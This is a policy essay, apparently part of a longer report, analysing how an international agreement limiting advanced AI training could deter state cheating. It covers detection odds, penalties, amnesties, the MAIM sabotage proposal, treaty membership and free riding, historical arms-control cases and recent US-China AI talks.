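### Doubtful penalties, false alarms and suspicion

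Even timely detection may not lead to a penalty. If the other members act on only half of the violations they discover, and otherwise let the cheat keep its gain, a 95% detection rate deters no better than a 47.5% rate with certain punishment. That rate is too low to deter cheating even when the gain is only as large as the penalty.

False alarms weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive. Let *α* be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest member, and *F* the cost to that member. Deterrence then requires

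*P* > (*G* + *αF*)/(*G* + *L*)

If *G*, *L* and *F* are equal and inspectors wrongly accuse one honest member in five, the required detection probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A more sensitive test can therefore make concealment more attractive if it also produces more false accusations. With these values, that would happen if a test raised the detection probability *P* by ten percentage points and the false accusation rate *α* by thirty.

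False alarms also waste inspectors' time and damage their credibility. Avenhaus shows that inspectors who are free to decide whether to inspect would therefore prefer to stop checking if they were sure that a state was complying, and the state could then cheat safely. In the model, inspectors can avoid this by announcing their policy beforehand, provided others believe they will keep to it. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections each year serves the same purpose.

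Suspicion of a rival can make cheating attractive even when neither side wants a race. Suppose that in Gan's example each country has a 35% chance of detecting the other's cheating in time, slightly more than the 32% needed. A country that trusts its rival should comply. But if it thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that its rival is already cheating, it does better on average by cheating too. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, it should comply unless it thinks there is more than about a 67% chance that its rival is cheating. Better detection therefore discourages cheating and also makes it safer for honest countries to comply when they suspect their rivals.

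Some Soviet scientists falsely believed that the United States still had a biological weapons programme. Inspections might have weakened that belief, although Soviet leaders could have kept the results from the scientists.

### The value of a lasting lead

A government may think that the first country to develop very advanced AI will dominate the others permanently. This belief makes *G* very large. It may also make *L* seem small, because a dominant country would have little reason to fear punishment.

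Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, show why fast detection may not solve this problem. They assume that discovery of a breach ends the agreement and starts an open race. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for continued cooperation, *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the cheat's chance of winning if it does not. Losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. Cheating does not pay as long as

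*W*(1 − *c*)*q* < 1

Fast detection keeps the cheat from building a head start, which brings *q* close to 0.5. It cannot bring *q* to zero, because the cheat could still win the race that follows. The table shows how high *q* must be before cheating is worthwhile.

| Value of winning (*W*) | 10% chance of catastrophe | 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | Cheating never pays |
| 2 | 56% | Cheating never pays |
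| 5 | 22% | 40% |
| 10 | 11% | 20% |

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for *W*. At that value, an agreement with quick detection looks fairly stable. But they estimate that *W* could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. If *W* is 5, cheating is worthwhile even if detection is instant, unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 60%.

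The model may also somewhat understate how tempting races are, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, although most governments would probably prefer losing.

A lead gained through concealment may not last. Parshall aims to find hidden sites within about two years, partly because secret computation loses value over time. Parshall assumes that under a treaty, training methods would improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%. At those rates, someone else could repeat a secret run two years later for about 40% of its original cost. This would limit the gain unless the owner had already used the model for something that others could not reverse, such as a military attack or much faster AI research. Deterrence, though, depends on how much the potential cheat believes it would gain.

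### What it costs to declare

Compliance is rarely free, as the basic calculation assumed. A declared programme has to pay for inspections, wait for approval and show outsiders how it works. An undeclared one avoids all of this unless somebody finds it. If declaring costs *D*, the condition for deterrence becomes

*P* > (*G* + *D*)/(*G* + *L*)

A company planning a run that the agreement would approve has nothing forbidden to gain, so *G* is zero. If declaring costs a quarter as much as the penalty for hiding the run, the company still does better by hiding it unless the detection probability exceeds 25%. If declaring costs more than the penalty, the company does better by hiding the run even if detection is certain.

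When declaring is burdensome, some actors hide programmes that are not dangerous in themselves. These programmes waste inspectors' time and make it harder to tell whether an unregistered cluster belongs to a secret weapons project or to a company that wanted to avoid the paperwork.

The most serious drawback of declaring a programme is probably exposure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their draft treaty could leak sensitive information. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose much more intrusive verification, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, code and records of how the companies use their chips.

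Choussat and Khoja think this would reveal little that a determined state could not already steal. Researchers change employers and publish their results, spies can bribe or coerce staff, and hackers can get into company networks. This argument may hold for many commercial laboratories today, but it is less convincing for a military laboratory, or for a company that has spent heavily on security and would have to open its systems to a rival government.

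Gan notes that Coe and Vaynman see transparency as a reason arms control is rare, since inspections that reassure a rival can also expose weaknesses it could exploit. Gan's estimates leave out this risk because they cover only the resources that monitoring uses.

### Benefits, amnesties and rewards

An agreement can make declaration more attractive by offering something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest security assistance and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If only declared programmes receive these benefits, they offset the disadvantages of declaring. If members receive them automatically but lose them when caught hiding a programme, they add to the penalty for concealment. Benefits that a country keeps regardless of its conduct may persuade it to join but give it no reason to declare.

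Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci (2021), writing about law enforcement in general, point out that the usual theory of deterrence leaves out such rewards and the option of staying out of a regulated activity. Either can reverse the theory's predictions. For example, a country that fears false accusations might decide not to join if members faced heavier penalties.

Amnesties are for actors who are already hiding a programme and want to stop. Suppose such a government no longer expects the programme to be useful and sees a 30% chance that others will eventually find it. If the full penalty is *L*, the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.3*L*. The government will stay silent if confession also brings the full penalty, and will confess only if the penalty for doing so is below 0.3*L*.

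If everyone expects a generous amnesty, it becomes safer to start a secret programme and confess when investigators get close. Competition authorities face a similar problem with price-fixing cartels. Many offer immunity only to the first company that confesses, so each cartel member has a reason to come forward before the others. An AI agreement could make the same offer to the developers, chip dealers and cloud companies involved in a secret training run. It could also deny immunity to anyone already under investigation and require whoever receives it to hand over the model.

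A one-time amnesty when the agreement begins seems easier to justify. The owners of chips smuggled into China, for example, are unlikely to register them if registration leads to prosecution or confiscation. An amnesty would reward past smuggling, but it would bring the chips onto the register, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

States have sometimes received lenient treatment after confessing. When South Korea disclosed its secret enrichment experiments in 2004, the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find it in non-compliance. After Libya gave up its nuclear programme, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. But in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A government deciding whether to confess therefore has to consider how long lenient treatment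 would last.

Rewards for informants work mainly by raising *P*, the chance of detection. Suppose 100 people know about a project and each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it within two years is about 18%, so a penalty deters only if it is more than 4.5 times the gain. If rewards and protection raise each person's annual chance of reporting to 0.5%, the two-year chance rises to 63%, and a penalty of 0.6 times the gain is enough.

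Paying informants a share of the fine is suited to cases against companies. A state that hides its own programme will not fine itself, so other governments would have to pay the rewards. They would also have to screen out reports invented for the money, since these would increase false alarms.

Police can also make it risky to recruit for a secret project. Scher suggests sting operations in which officers pose as organisers recruiting researchers or as customers looking for unregistered chips. After a few well-publicised cases, a real organiser would have trouble finding people who trusted the offer.

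### After detection

Disarmament negotiators in the late 1950s spent much of their time on how to detect violations. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection* (1961) that detection was only half the problem. The prospect of discovery deters a government from a violation only if it expects other countries to respond in ways that harm it more than the violation benefits it.

The response to German rearmament in the 1930s shows why a violator might not expect to be punished even when its violation is known. In March 1935 Germany announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Nobody disputed the facts, but three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of Britain's, far more than Versailles permitted.

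Evidence of a violation is often unclear. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, while the United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources. The United States left the treaty in 2019, but Russia kept the missile. Evidence of a secret training run could be even harder to publish, since it might come from a spy in the laboratory. The accused government could also claim that it was only using the chips to answer customers' questions.

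Formal procedures can stop a response even when the evidence is strong, as the Security Council's inaction over Syria's reactor showed. The United States and China can both veto the Council's resolutions, so it could not punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement. States could avoid this problem by agreeing on the response beforehand, as the parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. An AI agreement could suspend chip sales automatically when a member refused an inspection, unless a large majority of members objected.

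Punishment also harms those who impose it. In Gan's model, a country responds to cheating by restarting AI development, which recovers some influence over the outcome but costs money and makes catastrophe more likely. With Gan's values, which include a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race, the benefit of restarting is 1.2 and the loss is 0.8, so the threat is believable. If that chance is 55%, the benefit falls to 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.95, so the cheated country does better by doing nothing.

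Fear of catastrophe discourages a government from starting an AI race, as Aarne and Petrie's model shows, but it also makes a rival's threat to join the race less believable. An agreement that relies on this threat for deterrence may be weakest when its members think AI is most dangerous, and they would then need penalties other than building more AI.

Aarne and Petrie point out that once one secret data centre is discovered, the other members will wonder how many more exist, so an offer to close it may not satisfy them. They suggest that the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. This could restore some trust, but only if the other members still wanted the agreement to survive.

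### Fines, sanctions and the loss of chips

Fines are easy to impose on a company within a member's jurisdiction. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the EU AI Act's maximum of 3% is $1.5 billion. If a secret model would bring in $10 billion if undetected, that fine deters the company only when the chance of detection is above 87%. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, or 20% of turnover.

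A start-up may have too little money to pay even a modest fine, which limits what it can lose. Criminal penalties for individuals are harder to escape through bankruptcy. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, partly because investors would withdraw. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it would not apply to people working on their own government's orders.

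Economic sanctions can affect a state, but they usually take time and work best when the target depends on trade with countries that are willing to lose that trade. Most governments could afford to stop trading with a small economy, but few could do so with the United States or China, and companies that lost sales would press for exceptions. Scher and colleagues also list visa bans, which cost less to impose but would matter mainly to officials and researchers who wanted to travel.

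Withholding chips is better suited to an AI agreement. It directly limits what the offender can do next, and a few supplier governments can impose it without a Security Council vote. But it does not affect models the offender has already trained, and it is a weak threat against a state that makes its own chips or has stockpiled them. Supplier countries also lose sales, so their governments may not maintain the restrictions for long.

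Future hardware might allow members to act against chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that lose most of their functions unless their software is renewed periodically. Members could refuse to renew an offender's chips. However, whoever controls the renewals could also pressure a country that had done nothing wrong, so major powers may be reluctant to depend on such chips. A secret data centre would also probably use older chips without this feature, or chips whose owner had disabled it.

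### Deterrence by sabotage

A more forceful approach is to threaten to stop the project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expected great powers to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual tasks. States could make sabotage more predictable by agreeing which activities would provoke it and by starting with limited measures.

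Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible measures in order of severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to data centres, for example by hiring criminals to cut cables. The more severe ones include assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and even high-altitude nuclear explosions to destroy electronics. None requires the target to have joined an agreement, so MAIM could in principle constrain outsiders as well as members.

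In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics of the proposal. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues argued that sabotage might not deter a determined rival, because a country loses as much by stopping its project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. In the basic calculation, sabotage removes *G* but adds little to *L*. If *L* is close to zero, the detection probability needed to deter is close to 1.

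Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it does not deter. The rival has to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If the rival continues despite repeated warnings, its intentions become clearer. Sabotage might slow a known project in these ways, but it would do little to reduce the incentive to start a secret one.

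Critics also doubt that governments could see enough to act at the right time. Jason Ross Arnold warned that poor visibility and sudden advances could take states by surprise. David Abecassis suggested that AI systems could improve themselves to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts expect this to take months or years. They add that leading projects need billions of dollars of equipment in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide or move underground.

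Satellites can spot the largest data centres, but a state could divide the work among smaller sites that they would probably miss. Delaney lists distributed training and hardened underground data centres among the reasons sabotage might fail. An attacker also has to find most of the sites, while an inspector may need to find only one.

Escalation is a further objection. Rehman and colleagues feared that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would reduce it. Similarly, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main governments already share its basic assumptions, and that one of them may not. A government that saw its data centres as ordinary commercial property might treat an attack on them as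 the start of a war.

The critics also see no clear line whose crossing would justify sabotage. A country could expand its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully autonomous AI research as the main line, and argue that some vagueness can be useful. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down its power grid. Vagueness is more dangerous when neither side can see what the other is doing, because each has to guess both where the line is and whether the other has crossed it.

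Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as described. The three figures are personal judgements, and the same reasoning could apply with the countries reversed.

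The threat of sabotage could also make declarations less attractive. A government that tells inspectors where its largest cluster is may also be giving a rival a target. Iran has raised this objection to nuclear inspections, and after the attacks of 2025 and 2026 it is hard to dismiss. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, expect that states would accept inspections because they would prefer mutual visibility to an uncontrolled race. This seems plausible for sites that satellites can see anyway, but declaring a site that nobody has found would give up much of its protection against attack.

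## How many must join, and why some stay outside

A government that fears what a declaration would expose can stay outside an agreement rather than join and cheat. It can then build whatever it likes without breaking a promise, and it still benefits when rivals that have joined slow down. If enough governments reason this way, the agreement will have very few members.

### The pull of a free ride

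In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked how large an environmental treaty could become if no authority could make anyone join or stay. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, and the same test applies to arms control.

Suppose ten equal countries are each considering a limit on AI. A country that holds back gives up opportunities worth 5, and every country, including itself, gains 2 in safety. No country will hold back alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If *k* countries hold back, each of them gets 2*k* − 5, while each outsider gets 2*k*.

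| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

Only an agreement of three countries lasts. If one of the three leaves, the other two lose by holding back, so they stop as well and everyone ends up with zero, which is why each member prefers to stay. A fourth country would get 3 by joining, but it already gets 6 by staying outside. The ten countries end up with 45 in total, out of a possible 150.

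Barrett concluded that large treaties tend to be stable only when they achieve little. If restraint made each country safer by only 0.6, holding back would be worthwhile only with at least nine members, and all nine would stay. But even if all ten countries joined, the total gain would be only 10.

AI differs from this example in two ways, one that makes a small agreement more useful and one that makes it less so. About 82% of computing capacity is in the United States and China, so those two could achieve much more than any other pair. But if a single model built anywhere could endanger everyone, restraint by nine countries may be worth less than nine-tenths as much as restraint by ten. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett calls this a weakest-link problem. Smallpox could spread again from any country that still had it, so eradication had to reach all of them.

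Weakest-link problems require everyone to take part, but they also make free riding less attractive. A government that expects a very advanced model to kill its own people gains nothing by building one, so staying outside is tempting only for a government that expects to control the model. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is could therefore keep more countries out than the burden of joining does.

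George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Treaties that require more create more temptation to cheat and need stronger enforcement. In later work they argued that a treaty can require more if it starts with the most willing governments and admits the others afterwards.

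Suppose five equal countries would accept cuts in their largest training runs of up to 50%, 40%, 30%, 10% and 5%. A cut that all five accept can be no more than 5%, for a total of 25 percentage points. The three most willing countries could agree on 30%, for a total of 90 points, even if the other two did nothing. This is a good argument for starting with a small group when only the total cut matters, but it is much weaker if one of the two countries left out is the one most likely to build something dangerous.

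William Nordhaus (2015) studied how a climate treaty could require deep cuts and still attract many members. In his model of 15 regions, almost none joined a treaty without penalties. When members put a small tariff on all imports from outsiders, most regions joined at moderate carbon prices, though a price of $100 a ton was hard to sustain even with a 10% tariff. In the ten-country example, a country that leaves the full agreement raises its payoff from 15 to 18, so any penalty above 3 would keep everyone in.

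The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used a penalty of this kind. Members could not trade in the chemicals with outsiders, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Universal membership did not end concealment, however. In 2018 scientists reported that routine air samples showed emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air sampling could not expose a secret training run in the same way, because training releases nothing comparable into the air.

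### The nuclear outsiders

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it. The treaty recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. That includes China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, but not India. Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory ever since. Pakistan would not join without India, and Israel wanted nuclear weapons as insurance against larger neighbours. To join now, each would have to give up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

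Each of these governments had a particular enemy, and the general benefits of the treaty seemed small by comparison. None was mainly looking for a free ride. A penalty that would persuade a country to accept a modest carbon price may not sway one that thinks its survival is at stake.

The penalties did not last either. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1990 and imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It lifted most of the sanctions soon after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The nuclear exporters made their exception for India in 2008, again because members wanted something from an outsider.

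Even so, the treaty survived without the three outsiders. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. France and China joined in 1992 after more than twenty years outside, and Argentina and Brazil joined later that decade. The treaty could survive a few holdouts because an Indian bomb did not make Japan or Germany much less safe.

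Pakistan did the most serious damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty through A. Q. Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology to other countries. An actor outside an AI agreement could spread its technology much faster by publishing a model's weights. Members would then have to worry about the models an outsider releases as well as those it keeps to itself.

### A missile treaty without China

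China was a minor concern when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 such missiles. China had few accurate missiles of this kind, and nobody made its membership a condition of the treaty.

By 2017, China had one of the world's largest missile forces. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that year that about 95% of it would violate the INF Treaty if China were a member. In 2007, the United States and Russia had invited other countries to join, but China had little reason to accept. It would have lost most of its missiles, while the United States could have kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover.

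The United States gave Russia's violation as its formal reason for leaving in 2019. President Trump and the national security adviser, John Bolton, had also complained that China was free to build missiles that the treaty denied to the United States. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the decision. But within three weeks of leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty had banned, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, within range of China. At the very least, China's absence gave Washington less reason to repair the treaty.

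An agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country starts with little computing power and later acquires a great deal. The INF Treaty was in place for about three decades before a country outside it became a serious problem. AI capacity grows much faster than missile forces, so the problem would probably arise sooner for an AI agreement.

### Binding states without asking each of them

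The UN Security Council can sometimes impose duties on states that would never sign a treaty. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions, so each state consents once, when it joins the UN. The Council used this power in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession.

Resolution 1540 forbids all states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime for such actors to try to obtain these weapons, and must guard sensitive materials and control their export. These duties apply equally to India, Pakistan and Israel.

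UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation acting without the lawful authority of any state, so it does not cover governments' own weapons programmes. Pakistan, then a temporary member of the Council, voted for the resolution but ruled out any inspection of its nuclear sites. Some poorer states still lack the laws the resolution requires. A committee collects reports on what states have done, but it cannot inspect or punish them.

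A Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, could require every state to register large computing clusters and outlaw secret training by private groups. Companies would then have fewer places to train in secret. The resolution would need nine votes on the 15-member Council and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so none of those five could be bound against its will. It would not cover a government's own secret programme, because that government would be acting under its own lawful authority.

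### What inspection gives away

Rivals that both want to spend less on weapons still seldom agree to limit them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that inspection is the main reason. A government needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure that the rival is complying. But the same access can reveal where those forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely show enough to assure the other.

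Suppose a country would feel secure if inspectors could visit at least 40% of its rival's military sites, and the rival could safely open up to 60%. They can agree on any figure in that range. If the first country starts to worry about hidden programmes and wants access to 70%, they can no longer agree on a figure, even though both would still like an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq's fear of inspectors had some basis. The United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998, and the next month American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

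Daley thinks AI could make the trade-off worse. Better software for analysing inspection data would find more violations, but it would also let inspectors infer more secrets from the same records. Any remaining uncertainty would give the agreement's domestic opponents a reason to demand more access. Chips that cryptographically confirm how they were used, without revealing training details, could ease the problem at declared sites. They would not help at undeclared sites, where inspectors have to look inside buildings that may hold something else.

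The 1963 dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests shows how a search for hidden activity can keep states out of an agreement. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, but the United States asked for seven. Khrushchev saw inspectors as potential spies, while Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty.

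The difference between three and seven inspections had some technical importance. Suppose instruments left 50 events a year unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would give a 6% chance of visiting the site of any one secret test, and seven would give 14%. If a country carried out three secret tests in a year, the chance of visiting at least one site would be about 17% with three inspections and 37% with seven. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, but neither three nor seven inspections would have come close to guaranteeing a visit to a test site.

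The Soviet Union would not have accepted seven inspections, and the US Senate would probably have rejected a treaty with only three. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five might not have saved it. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. That treaty provided for no inspections, and more than 100 countries signed it within months. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

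### A coalition that starts with two countries

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt to the development of superintelligence must eventually extend to every country. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They argue that the two countries can start without everyone's signature because together they have enough influence to bring other developers in or hold them back.

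The proposal's strongest support comes from the supply chain. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would control almost every way to get an advanced chip. Outsiders would have only the chips they already owned. Most countries with large stocks also depend on trade with the United States or China, so the coalition could put pressure on them.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, describes in a post on partial membership how countries outside the agreement could create problems even without building superintelligence. They could host research that members had banned, hire researchers who wanted to leave, or develop methods that need fewer chips. Their companies could also undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave. Each outsider also adds to the cost of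 monitoring, which a few countries bear in the early years.

The coalition would offer newcomers supervised access to its computers and help with the cost of compliance. Members would deny outsiders chips and ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or assist prohibited research anywhere, so moving abroad would not free a researcher from the rules. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, making them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

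A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, whereas the NPT requires three months' notice. This addresses the problem North Korea exposed, though a government determined to leave could refuse to hand over its chips.

If anyone, member or not, came close to building superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The lack of consent matters most here, because the UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and an outsider has broken no promise. The team cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage of Iran's programme as precedents, but North Korea is a weak one because it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

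The team also expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete, leaving the outsiders weaker every year. It acknowledges that better methods developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel the members' computing advantage, but thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. Scher and colleagues say the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist.

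### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a wider agreement would be worse than none, because it would bind only the countries that keep their word. They say that courts in the United States enforce treaties and companies obey them, while in China the Communist Party decides whether anyone has to comply. They add that China is behind in leading models and chips, so a limit that slowed everyone would help it catch up even if it complied, and more if it cheated.

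Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could check compliance, because missiles can be counted but the same AI model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. Past cooperation makes them more pessimistic. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, and some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They want the United States to deny chips, equipment, software and talent to China and its allies unilaterally, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite independent estimates that the advantage from controlling these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could achieve ten.

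Unequal compliance is a serious concern because equal rules could leave two countries with very different chances of hiding a programme. A company in California has employees who can talk to journalists and a board that fears prosecution, while a Chinese military laboratory has neither.

The argument about inspection is weaker because it concerns how people use a finished model, while most proposed agreements limit the training of new ones, which takes large numbers of chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves treat those chips as something governments can track and withhold. They cite smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud services as evidence that nobody could enforce an agreement, but the same evasion would weaken their own policy. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article that makes this case, after one of them had worked out the ideas in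 conversation with it.

If one country acted alone to deny China chips, China would remain free to train whatever it could, with no duty to declare anything. It would also have a strong reason to build its own supply chain. As the controls lost their effect, the United States would face a rival that had its own chips and was bound by no agreement. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that the United States would face a rival with its own chips even under an agreement, and would have a smaller lead over it.

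### Slowing down and keeping a lead

A middle option between a broad coalition and no agreement is to slow down while China stays outside. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, then developers in democracies would agree on common limits, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

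According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He thinks a Chinese lead would risk both badly controlled AI and military domination. In December he went further and backed a pause, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

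If American companies worked at half their normal speed and Chinese companies at full speed, a six-month American lead would last only a year. If chip controls also held Chinese companies to three-quarters of their normal speed, it would last two years. This explains why Amodei, in his essay, also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times saw little difference between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't, because they believed both wanted to contain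 China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). These are partisan sources, but a government that believed these claims would have no reason to join Amodei's third step.

Bauschard adds that a large American lead might tempt China to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that one group of countries cannot govern risks as large as those Amodei describes. It proposes a UN process on verification and a certifying body that countries outside the group would also accept as legitimate.

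*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the same Chinese objection. It argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should instead use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that restrains both countries.

A threat of this kind differs from a permanent embargo because China can end it by joining. Suppose China values keeping its freedom to develop AI 2 points more than joining, and values access to foreign chips at 4 points. The table gives China's payoff under each policy.

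| American policy | China stays outside | China joins |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips whatever China does | 6 | 4 |
| Withhold chips only while China stays outside | 6 | 8 |

China is better off staying outside under the first policy but joining under the second. Nordhaus's tariff works like the second policy, because a country escapes it by joining. Amodei relies on pressure, as do Goldstein and Salib, but pressure meant to preserve a lead over a country can defeat efforts to pressure it into joining.

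The second policy has its own drawbacks. If China later cheated or left, it would still have the chips it had been sold as a reward for joining, so the United States would want them kept in monitored buildings. China would have to believe that sales would continue after it had accepted the agreement's limits. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two countries soon agreed to a truce.

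### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two results.

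Neither result limits training or requires anyone to declare it. The closest parallel from 1963 is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June, a few weeks before they concluded the limited test ban. A similar hotline could let one government ask another about a suspicious data centre before acting on a mistake, but the other could decline to answer.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were. It added that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions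 just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) noted that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

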